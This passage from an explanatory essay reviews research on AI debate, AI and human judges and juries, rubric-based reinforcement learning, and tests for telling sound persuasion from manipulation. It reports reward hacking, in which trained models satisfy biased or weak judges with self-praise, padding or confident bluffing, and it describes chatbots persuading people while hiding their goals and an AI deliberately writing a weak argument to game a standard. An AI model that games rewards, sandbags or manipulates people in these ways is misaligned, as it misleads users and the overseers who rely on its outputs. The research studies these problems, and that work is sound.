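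| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Reading comprehension | AI models that could read the story | People who could not | 60% (no arguments) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 68 people in 448 debates | 63.2% (before the debate) | 70.1% |
| Recchia and colleagues, smaller test | Law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5, one argument per side | 192 people, half of whom saw the arguments | 69% (chat only) | 73% |
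| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 92 people | 41.3% (before the debate) | 57.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | AI models | 369 people | Not tested | 63% or 41%, depending on the story and speaking order |

The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable, because some questions were much harder than others. Within rows, debate usually helped, and it helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't seen. Where judges relied on their own knowledge and the debaters' arguments, the best estimate of debate's benefit is probably the seven-point gain in Rahman and colleagues' study, which comes from the largest number of debates.

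The effect of rhetoric in Liu and colleagues' experiment is about as large as that gain. Suppose judges side with the truth 57.6% of the time, as they did in Carro and colleagues' study, and the dishonest debater alone then adopts rhetoric that moves verdicts by 8.6 points. If the effects add up, the judges are right 49% of the time, which is about chance. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different questions, but it shows how an opponent can make judges more accurate on average and still leave them vulnerable to a debater that exploits their weaknesses.

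In training, both debaters would learn to use rhetoric, and its effects might cancel out. This could be why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' study, where both sides improved, while rhetoric easily moved verdicts in Liu and colleagues' study, where only one side had it. Nobody in these experiments gave both sides the same rhetorical devices, so we don't know whether the effects would cancel out. The devices might still help the dishonest side more, because jargon or padding that draws attention away from physical evidence mostly hurts the side that has the evidence. In the detective debates, judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the other judges were right 46% of the time.

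### AI judges before the same debates

AI judges would be cheaper than people, but reading a debate doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to AI models that could already answer most of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

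The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. Sonnet may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, while Gemma was too weak to assess their arguments. Human judges, who presumably had the largest gap, don't fit this pattern neatly. The researchers also suggest that debate helps judges who lack information more than judges who have to give up a belief.

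Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people. When they told it to answer as a particular person, with that person's age, politics and opinions about the pandemic, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. It isn't obvious why pretending to be a sceptic should make a model more accurate, and when Carro and colleagues gave AI judges opinions in a similar way, the judges did no better than people.

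AI judges also respond to skilful argument. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reports on a study of 20 AI systems that decided legal cases after hearing two AI advocates. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme contests. Some of those wins may reflect better legal points and not just better delivery, but the result would still depend heavily on which model each party could afford.

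### Whether a jury does better than a single judge

Courts have long used juries so that a verdict doesn't depend on one person's weaknesses. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that juries could also make judge hacking harder, because an argument that exploits one person's error may not work on someone who makes different errors.

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Accord* (2026), which describes a system for settling disputes on a blockchain, states it for a jury of N people, where N is odd. Suppose that each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

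P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of N. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more accurate. If p is below one half, a larger jury is worse.

But real jurors are not independent, because they read the same debate and have many of the same biases. Let ρ be the correlation between two jurors' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. By a standard formula, N jurors are then worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine jurors are worth about two if ρ = 0.44, and hardly more than one if ρ = 0.95.

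Studies of AI juries suggest that correlations this high are normal. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had one model judge the same answers several times, and on one benchmark found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. Extra votes barely changed accuracy. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single AI judge outperformed a panel, because the weaker judges' votes were redundant and diluted its own. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, at three times the cost.

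People probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do, so juries of people are more promising than juries of copies. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debates. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

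Most of that increase came from the debate, not the voting. Individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so majority voting added about one point and weighting by confidence added about four. The researchers formed these groups from verdicts they had already collected, and the percentages are based on only 72 groups.

Discussion didn't help either. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

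Discussion sometimes made AI jurors less accurate. In one set of panels, all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers had instructed some to start with a correct belief and others with a mistaken one. Minority jurors who were right gave in to the majority more often than those who were wrong. In panels of three, correct minorities gave in 25.8% of the time and incorrect ones 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. When the researchers required the three-juror panels to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

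Mixed panels, made up of different models playing people of different backgrounds, showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven, correct minorities gave in to the majority 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%. Deliberation raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so we can't tell which kind of variety mattered. They also didn't test whether people on a like-minded jury behave like copies of Claude.

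Even a varied jury mainly protects against errors that occur by chance. Suppose a misleading claim fools each of nine jurors with an independent probability of 20%. It then fools a majority only about 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. But if a debater can try 50 such claims in training, the chance that at least one fools the majority is about 63%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results concern average error. Voudouris and colleagues consider the crucial case to be the worst one over all the claims a debater could steer the jury towards.

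### Nearly every question had a known answer

The debates in these human experiments were about what happens in a story, what a law says, whether a technology exists or who committed a crime, and the researchers had an answer key for each. In Quanta Magazine, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to this in the 2024 experiments. She argued that tests with clearly right and wrong answers may tell us about subjects like mathematics, but that many other questions are "very gray" and need nuance.

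Researchers choose factual questions because they want to know whether debate makes judges more accurate. On a question without an agreed answer, they can measure how many people change their minds but can't tell whether those changes are improvements. Carro and colleagues name one exception to the use of factual questions, their own 2025 study of AI debaters on subjective questions. It measured how persuasive the debaters were when they argued for or against their own prior beliefs, not whether the judges' opinions improved.

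The factual questions were also fairly simple. Those used by Carro and colleagues were hard because people didn't know the subject, but answering them took few steps of reasoning. Once a debater explained that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, a judge only had to decide whether to believe it. The debate about closing the clinic, by contrast, ended in a value judgement.

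## Whether fixed rubrics make judgement harder to sway

Before hearing any plans, the residents on the panel could agree on a list of what a good plan must include, to protect themselves against persuasive speeches about the clinic. They would then only have to check each plan against the list. A list like this, with a weight for each criterion, is a *rubric*.

The judge gives each criterion a mark sₖ, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. If wₖ is the criterion's weight, the answer's score is

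Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

or the share of the total weight that it earns. Rubrics can also list faults, in which case an answer earns the weight by avoiding them.

A rubric removes some ways to sway a judge. A good overall impression helps a plan only if it changes the marks on particular criteria. The order of the plans should matter less, because the residents compare each plan with the list rather than with the previous plan. A charming speaker gains no points from a story about a dying teacher, because the story meets no criterion. But people still choose the criteria, set their weights and decide whether a plan meets each one, and an author may be able to influence any of these decisions.

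A rubric can also favour the wrong answer when everyone marks it correctly. Suppose the panel compares a plan to close the clinic with a plan to open it only three days a week:

| Criterion | Weight | Close the clinic | Open three days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient lives within 30 minutes of a clinic | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The plan lists the other clinics in the region | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It states the yearly saving | 2 | 1 | 0 |
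| It gives a timetable | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| It names the official in charge | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 13 | 8/13 = 62% | 7/13 = 54% |

The plan to close the clinic fails the most important criterion but wins because of the points it gets for paperwork. Raising that criterion's weight from 5 to 7 would reverse the result, but adding another easy criterion worth 2 points would restore it. The panel would have to give the most important criterion more weight than all the others combined to ensure that a plan that meets it always beats one that doesn't.

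### Teachers marking the same essay

Schools are a good place to test how rubrics affect people, because researchers can give many graders the same essay and change only what they know about its author. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 23 analyses of such experiments, with 1,935 graders. It found that learning something irrelevant about the student, such as race, looks or earlier marks, shifted grades by 0.36 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical essay to about the 64th percentile.

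In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021), David Quinn of the University of Southern California describes an experiment testing whether a rubric reduces such bias. He had 1,549 American teachers read a short account of a weekend, supposedly written by a boy in second grade. One version named the boy's brother Dashawn, to suggest a Black family, and the other named him Connor, to suggest a white one. On a vague scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", about 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the same teachers then used a rubric that asked only how well the boy recounted an event, with about 37% giving each version one of the top two ratings.

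This is encouraging, but the rubric always came second, had four levels instead of seven and asked a narrower question. If about half the teachers saw each version, each difference also has a margin of error of nearly five points either way. The original gap is then only just distinguishable from chance, and a gap of a few points could have remained under the rubric.

Jackson (2016), in *The Influence of Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias on Grading*, found no such benefit. About 215 people graded an essay about computers under a man's name, a woman's name or no name, and half of them used a rubric. The rubric lowered grades by about eight points for both the man and the woman, but hardly changed the difference between them, which was 3.5 points without it and 3.1 with it. It also didn't make grades significantly more consistent. Jackson suggests that the rubric may even have strengthened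 the effect of unconscious stereotypes on the woman's grades, but most tests of this were not statistically significant.

Rubrics may work less well than expected because of the *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. *Companion Studies of Rater Halo and Uniqueness of Analytic Scores* found evidence of it when the same person scored an essay on several qualities. The researchers could distinguish at most two separate qualities in those scores. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a large standardised writing test and found that the rubric's usual grid layout led markers to give the kind of scores that researchers would normally blame on a halo effect.

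The panel could avoid the halo effect by having each resident mark a different criterion, so that no single impression would affect the whole score. But then one resident would decide whether a plan met the vital criterion, and the plan's author would only have to persuade that resident.

Choosing the criteria early seems to matter more. In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria*, participants chose between male and female applicants for jobs that people associate with one sex. They decided that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than rating the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. Similarly, a resident who already likes the plan to close the clinic could decide, after reading it, that timetables matter most.

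### Rubrics as training rewards

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answers, but no program can check medical advice. Many developers now use rubrics for tasks like this. An AI judge scores each answer against criteria for that request, and the score becomes the reward. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, but language models write many of the rubrics that developers use in training.

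Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish these case-specific rubrics from a *constitution*, a set of general principles that applies to every request. They also point out that both are texts, so their wording and format can affect the scores. Splitting a judgement into criteria therefore doesn't rule out framing effects, because the wording of each criterion may still influence the judge.

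Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a model exploits such a judge. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with about 26 criteria each. At regular intervals, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same criteria. The researchers then calculated what share of the model's newly earned credit all three rejected.

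When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, as the model increasingly learned to satisfy the judge instead of the criteria. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The better judge helped a great deal, but it still gave undeserved credit throughout training.

In about a third of the 53,447 mistakes, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. For example, a judge might credit an answer that tells a patient to stop taking a drug when the criterion is "stop taking it and call a doctor". In another third, the judge filled in something the answer had not stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The better judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests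 that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking criteria written in ordinary language rather than from one model's quirks.

### High scores for worse answers

A model can also exploit the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the better judge to its version before training. The three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

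This is probably because the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. Someone writing a medical rubric can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell slightly. This is a correlation, and the researchers ran each training setup only once, so other causes are possible.

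The comparison also relies on AI judges' overall impressions, which rubrics are supposed to replace. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows why this is a problem. It trained models with rubrics in four subjects, then asked two AI judges, who were given no rubric, whether they preferred the trained or untrained model. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained one. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

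Because the judges disagreed about science, their overall preferences can't serve as an answer key, but the medical result has other support. The researchers also scored the models on criteria that practising physicians had written and that weren't used in training. After training, the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on these criteria, while it rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the rubrics that such research normally reports. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

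A developer needs a way to notice this during training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose comparing the answers the model gives with the rubric to those it gives without it. With the weak judge, the two kinds of answer became more alike for a while, then stopped converging at about the point where the three stronger models' scores peaked. This gives the developer a reason to stop training even though the reward is still rising. However, the comparison can only detect that the model has stopped learning to follow the rubric, and can't show whether the rubric's criteria are wrong.

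### Self-praise and unanswerable questions

Even with a fixed rubric, a biased judge can reward charm. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge and trained a model on its scores. In each run, they added 0.5 to an answer's score if it had one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a particular format, a blessing or praise of its own quality. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On medical questions, its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise, and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

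The experiment shows which biases a model tends to find first, but because the bonus was artificial, it doesn't show how often real judges have biases this strong. The model exploited a feature sooner if it was already more common in good answers, probably because training reinforced both together. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words after about 116 training steps and the bonus for self-praise after about 478. A developer who watches only for blatant flattery may therefore miss a bias that looks like part of a good answer.

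Rubrics can also reward bluffing. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write rubrics for 150 questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. The researchers counted the rubric as exploited if this answer was dishonest and scored at least as well as an honest one. This happened for 8% of the rubrics from the best model and 26% of those from the worst.

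One question required a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, with no hedging. The evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. A confident answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

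When the researchers instead wrote rubrics from a description of what an honest answer would say, none of the 45 hardest questions produced an exploit. A rubric can therefore reward honesty about such questions, but only if its author knows in advance that they have no answer. The measured rates also depend heavily on which checker assesses the answers for dishonesty. For one model's rubrics on those 45 questions, changing only the AI checker raised the rate from 33% to either 76% or 67%.

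### Dropping criteria at random

One proposed repair is to make the scoring criteria unpredictable during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They still scored all answers to the same question on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfied a single criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary to count as "well organised", no longer raised the score every time.

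The experiment used science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger judge to measure quality. Without dropout, quality peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. With dropout, it still fell by 18.0 points at the lower rate and 16.4 at the higher one. Averaged over the last 200 steps, quality was 7 points higher with the higher dropout rate than with ordinary training. On medical questions, the largest gain for any model size was 3 points.

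Dropout hardly changed the peak, so a developer who could stop at the right moment would gain little from it. It may be most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop, and it requires no extra judging. It works less well if several criteria cover nearly the same thing. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, three near-duplicates all disappear only one time in eight (0.5³). The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

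### Scoring criteria jointly

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to the criteria. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model that replaced its key recommendation with an extra medical term would therefore receive a higher reward.

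The ProRubric method sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the chances of meeting the criteria are independent, raising the chance of meeting one increases the expected score in proportion to the group's weight multiplied by the chance of meeting all the others. A model that usually misses a vital criterion therefore gains little from getting better at the easy ones in the same group.

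Suppose the panel scores the clinic plans jointly, with the criterion about living near a clinic and the list of other clinics in one group, and the three administrative criteria in a second. The plan to close the clinic now earns only the second group's 6 points out of 13, or 46%. The three-day plan earns the first group's 7 points, or 54%, and wins. But if it had omitted the list of other clinics, it would have scored zero. Joint scoring stops a bad answer from making up for a serious failure, but it can also reject a good answer because of a trivial omission.

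In training, ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing its score on the ordinary rubrics, but the untrained model had scored 54.1. The researchers respond that the untrained model's cautious replies failed most of the other requirements. Length was not the main cause of the decline from 54.1, since shortening the answers by 42% barely changed the score on the physicians' criteria.

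Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered a third of the loss. Letting the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which is surprising because it partly restores the overall judgement that rubrics were meant to replace. A judge who assesses the work as a whole can recognise that one failure outweighs everything else, but this also gives the author another chance to influence the score through presentation.

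### Testing rubrics with adversarial answers

Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one AI agent to write answers that meet every criterion but are still bad. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

In one example, a rubric required only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France. An answer that did so but placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the agents added a check for that error. The researchers tested the revised rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Models trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15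 comparisons.

This resembles the search for bugs in Lean's kernel, but a bad answer with full marks, unlike a proof of `False`, exposes a loophole only if someone recognises that the answer is bad. Here an AI judge had to do that, and if it shares a blind spot with the judge used in training, the loophole stays open. Each repair also applies to only one question's rubric. An agent that attacks the rubric before training can't anticipate everything a model will try later, so developers might still want a critic during training.

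### A rubric compared with a formal statement

An answer can meet every criterion without doing what the rubric's author wanted, just as a proof can establish the wrong theorem. But the kernel checks a proof mechanically, whereas a person or an AI model has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Even the better judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study disagreed with the majority of the stronger models on about 8% of medical criteria. With 26 criteria per question, that is about two disagreements per answer. An answer that fails some criteria also gets credit for the others, while the kernel rejects a proof with any false step.

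Stricter criteria could reduce disagreements, but they work badly in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a third plan would replace the clinic with a van that brings dialysis to patients' homes. Those patients would no longer have to travel, yet the plan fails the criterion that every patient must live within 30 minutes of a clinic. The panel could change the criterion to "patients have adequate access to care", which the van would meet. But whoever proposed closing the clinic could then argue that two hours on a free bus is adequate too, and the residents' decision would again depend on how well someone argued.

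The panel could instead keep the strict rule and add an exception for vans, but it can't list an exception for every plan someone might propose. Developers face the same problem when a model finds a new trick during training. Some revise their rubrics as training goes on, but Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift from their original purpose. If the residents revise their criteria after reading the plans, they can also choose whichever ones favour the plan they already like, as the participants in *Constructed Criteria* did.

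## How to tell a sound change of mind from a manipulated one

A judge who couldn't be swayed by any argument could never learn from one. If the residents on the panel had agreed to ignore everything they heard at the meeting, a speech about a dying teacher couldn't have swayed them, but neither could the news that a neighbour needs dialysis three times a week. Similarly, Lean's kernel can check what follows from its axioms but not whether they are the right ones.

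Moral judgement seems to need this openness even more than mathematics does. Nobody has a complete list of moral axioms, and people often discover that a principle is too simple when someone describes a case where it works badly. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, counts the ability to adjust one's beliefs, values and preferences in light of new information as a rational capacity. A judge without this ability might be consistent but still judge badly.

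A judge can be open to reasons without being persuadable in the sense defined at the start, depending on which features of an argument change the verdict. A good judge's verdict can change because of the dialysis but not because the speaker's voice trembles.

Researchers can test whether the information in a conversation justified a change of mind when they know what each option is worth. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared people with a simulated rational agent that considered only the information revealed in each conversation. In one condition, OpenAI's model o3 persuaded 51% of people, but the same information would have persuaded the rational agent only 2% of the time. People who responded to something other than the information weren't necessarily wrong, though. People and the agent chose differently in 39% of cases. In about half of those,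 the person's choice was better given full information, and in the rest the two choices looked equally good. The panel can't use this method because nobody knows the value of keeping the clinic open.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from honest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

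Subliminal advertising would clearly bypass reason if it worked the way people imagine, but hardly any real tactic does so as completely. Some philosophers therefore require only that manipulative influence be hidden. This fits framing effects well, but not nagging or guilt trips, whose targets usually know what is happening. Others count any non-rational influence as manipulation, which would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, and even asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour. If we accept such appeals to emotion as reasons, we still have to work out which appeals to emotion are manipulative.

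On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or an excessive interest in something trivial, as Iago does to Othello. The account explains why a dialysis patient's tears needn't be manipulative, because if the journey is as bad as her distress suggests, the residents are right to feel sympathy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says this view avoids the counterexamples that defeated accounts based on hidden influence or bypassed reason, but argues that it still fails, partly because peer pressure can work without any false belief or inappropriate emotion.

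Pressure accounts of manipulation cover cases like the one Faden, Beauchamp and King describe, in which a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to please the doctor, without being convinced that it is the best choice. But pressure doesn't explain Iago's trickery. Robert Noggle tries to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both lead people into mistakes, since pressure works when people act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition will work, and that influences only resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees.

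Gorin argues that even giving someone good reasons can be manipulative. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and until then gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust them. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks they manipulated you all along, although everything they told you was true and you had good reason to believe it.

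The speaker in this example had bad motives, but your verdicts during those two months were correct. An honest speaker can also mislead a judge with jargon. The speaker's motives therefore don't determine whether a verdict is sound, so a test of a judge should examine what the verdict depended on. An assessor can then test judges against AI systems without first deciding whether those systems have intentions.

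Looking for manipulative language is also not enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people. A developer who filtered out transcripts containing such tactics could therefore keep many verdicts that the model had swayed by other means.

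### Tests that need no answer key

The simplest test is to give the judge the same case again in different words, with the two sides in the opposite order. If the verdict changes, the developer shouldn't use that verdict as a training signal. People remember their earlier answers, so it is better to give each version to a different group. Passing the test doesn't show that a verdict is sound, though, because a resident who always votes with the mayor would also pass.

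A verdict should also survive the best argument against it. Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate. If every new statement still changes their minds near the end, the debate isn't working. This test would catch a judge who agrees with whoever spoke last. But someone has to find the best counter-argument, which may be impossible if the original argument is obfuscated. A stubborn judge would also pass the test without understanding either side.

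Another test is to reveal how the speaker persuaded the judge and ask whether the judge still agrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs", but notes that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. One of Gorin's examples shows how the test might work. A doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to turn down an expensive treatment, and truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it. She refuses, but would have insisted on the treatment if the doctor had said 90% survive. If someone later explained to her how the wording had affected her choice, she would probably want to change her answer.

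Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a related kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because at least 98% of people in every group could tell they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it had to argue for and an order to hide its goal.

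The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups, and people who knew its goal may have dismissed good evidence along with bad, so the result doesn't show that half the original effect was manipulation. Some distrust was reasonable, because a speaker with orders to argue for one side will leave out facts that favour the other. The disclosure also came before the conversation, so it tested whether people could resist persuasion, not whether they stood by a verdict they had already reached. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, many people defended moral opinions they had never expressed, so a judge asked afterwards may be as ready to defend a verdict they have just announced.

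### The two-sided test

Another test measures how much judges' verdicts depend on which side they hear. One randomly chosen group of judges hears only the best case for a claim A, such as "the town should close the clinic", and the rest hear only the best case against it. For example, 80% of the first group might accept A and 70% of the second group might reject it.

As in the disease problem, random assignment makes the groups alike, so about 20% of all judges would not accept A even after hearing the case for it. About 30% would not reject it even after hearing the case against it. If these are entirely different people, they make up 50% of the judges. At least 50% would therefore have followed whichever side they heard:

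If a judge has a 0.8 probability of accepting a claim after hearing the case for it, and a 0.7 probability of rejecting it after hearing the case against it, then the probability that the judge would follow whichever side they heard is at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

This is an example of the Fréchet inequalities, which *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) uses to derive similar bounds. They also give an upper limit, the smaller of the two percentages, so between 50% and 70% of judges would follow either side. Both extremes fit the results:

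| What the judge would do | Fewest followers | Most followers |
|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever side they hear | 50% | 70% |
| Accept A after either case | 30% | 10% |
| Reject A after either case | 20% | 0% |
| Disagree with whichever side they hear | 0% | 20% |

Tian and Pearl studied the general version of this quantity, the probability that an outcome "would respond to x both ways", in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). Here x is the side the judge hears. With 100 judges in each group, the estimated minimum of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The test can also be uninformative. If 60% of the first group accept A and 40% of the second reject it, the minimum is zero, and possibly neither case changed anyone's mind.

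The test doesn't show which verdict is right. It doesn't even show that the judges reasoned badly, because the two cases contain different evidence, unlike the two descriptions in the disease problem. A juror who hears only the prosecution has good reason to lean towards conviction.

It does show that letting one side speak alone would be unsafe. After hearing only A's advocate, 80% of the judges accept A, and after hearing only its opponent, 70% reject it. So a dishonest advocate with no opponent would mislead at least 70% of the judges whether A is true or false, and we can calculate this without knowing which is the case. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments had a similar two-sided design, though they measured changes in belief, not verdicts.

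To measure how much an advocate's skill sways judges, researchers could give every judge the same written facts from both sides and randomly choose which side gets the more skilful advocate. If the advocates may not add facts or reasons, judges who would side with the more skilful advocate in either case are responding to the presentation.

### Standards that contradictory arguments cannot both meet

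Barstad has proposed a way to apply a similar idea to the standards that arguments must meet. It is a sketch for future, very capable AI systems, and works roughly like this:

1. An AI system breaks an argument into steps small enough for a person to assess separately, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about.
2. A program scores the argument, partly by predicting whether human reviewers would agree with each step.
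3. AI systems try to write one high-scoring argument for a claim and another for its opposite.
4. If both succeed, people stop trusting that scoring program, and AI systems compete to propose a better one.

Barstad calls a standard's tolerance for contradictory conclusions its "wiggle room". Like Gopinathan's proof of `False`, a pair of high-scoring arguments for opposite conclusions exposes a fault even if nobody knows which argument contains the error. The two-sided test examines one claim and two prepared cases, whereas Barstad's systems would search many claims for the worst contradiction they can find, which brings Barstad's method closer to measuring worst-case error.

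However, a standard can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. For example, a scoring program could give low marks to every argument for keeping the clinic open. Barstad would prevent this by restricting what the program can ask about an argument, so it can't base the score on the conclusion. But these restrictions don't remove a bias that all the reviewers share, and Barstad accepts that little wiggle room doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. The method also requires AI systems to try equally hard on both sides. If one deliberately wrote a poor argument for the truth, the standard would look more reliable than it was. Barstad leaves open how to prevent that.

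Stricter standards also settle fewer questions. Barstad suggests that it may be possible to eliminate most wiggle room in mathematics and computer science but not elsewhere. In the clinic dispute, reviewers might agree both that a town shouldn't make sick people travel for hours to save money and that it should spend its health budget where it helps the most people. The first principle supports keeping the clinic, and the second could support closing it. A standard fails if it scores both arguments highly, but one strict enough to exclude both would leave the panel without an answer. In the terms used earlier, the stricter standard would be sounder but less complete.

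### AI debates about subjective questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied debates on questions without agreed answers, such as whether a scientist should continue a project after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. The researchers first asked four AI models for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one. They discarded every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

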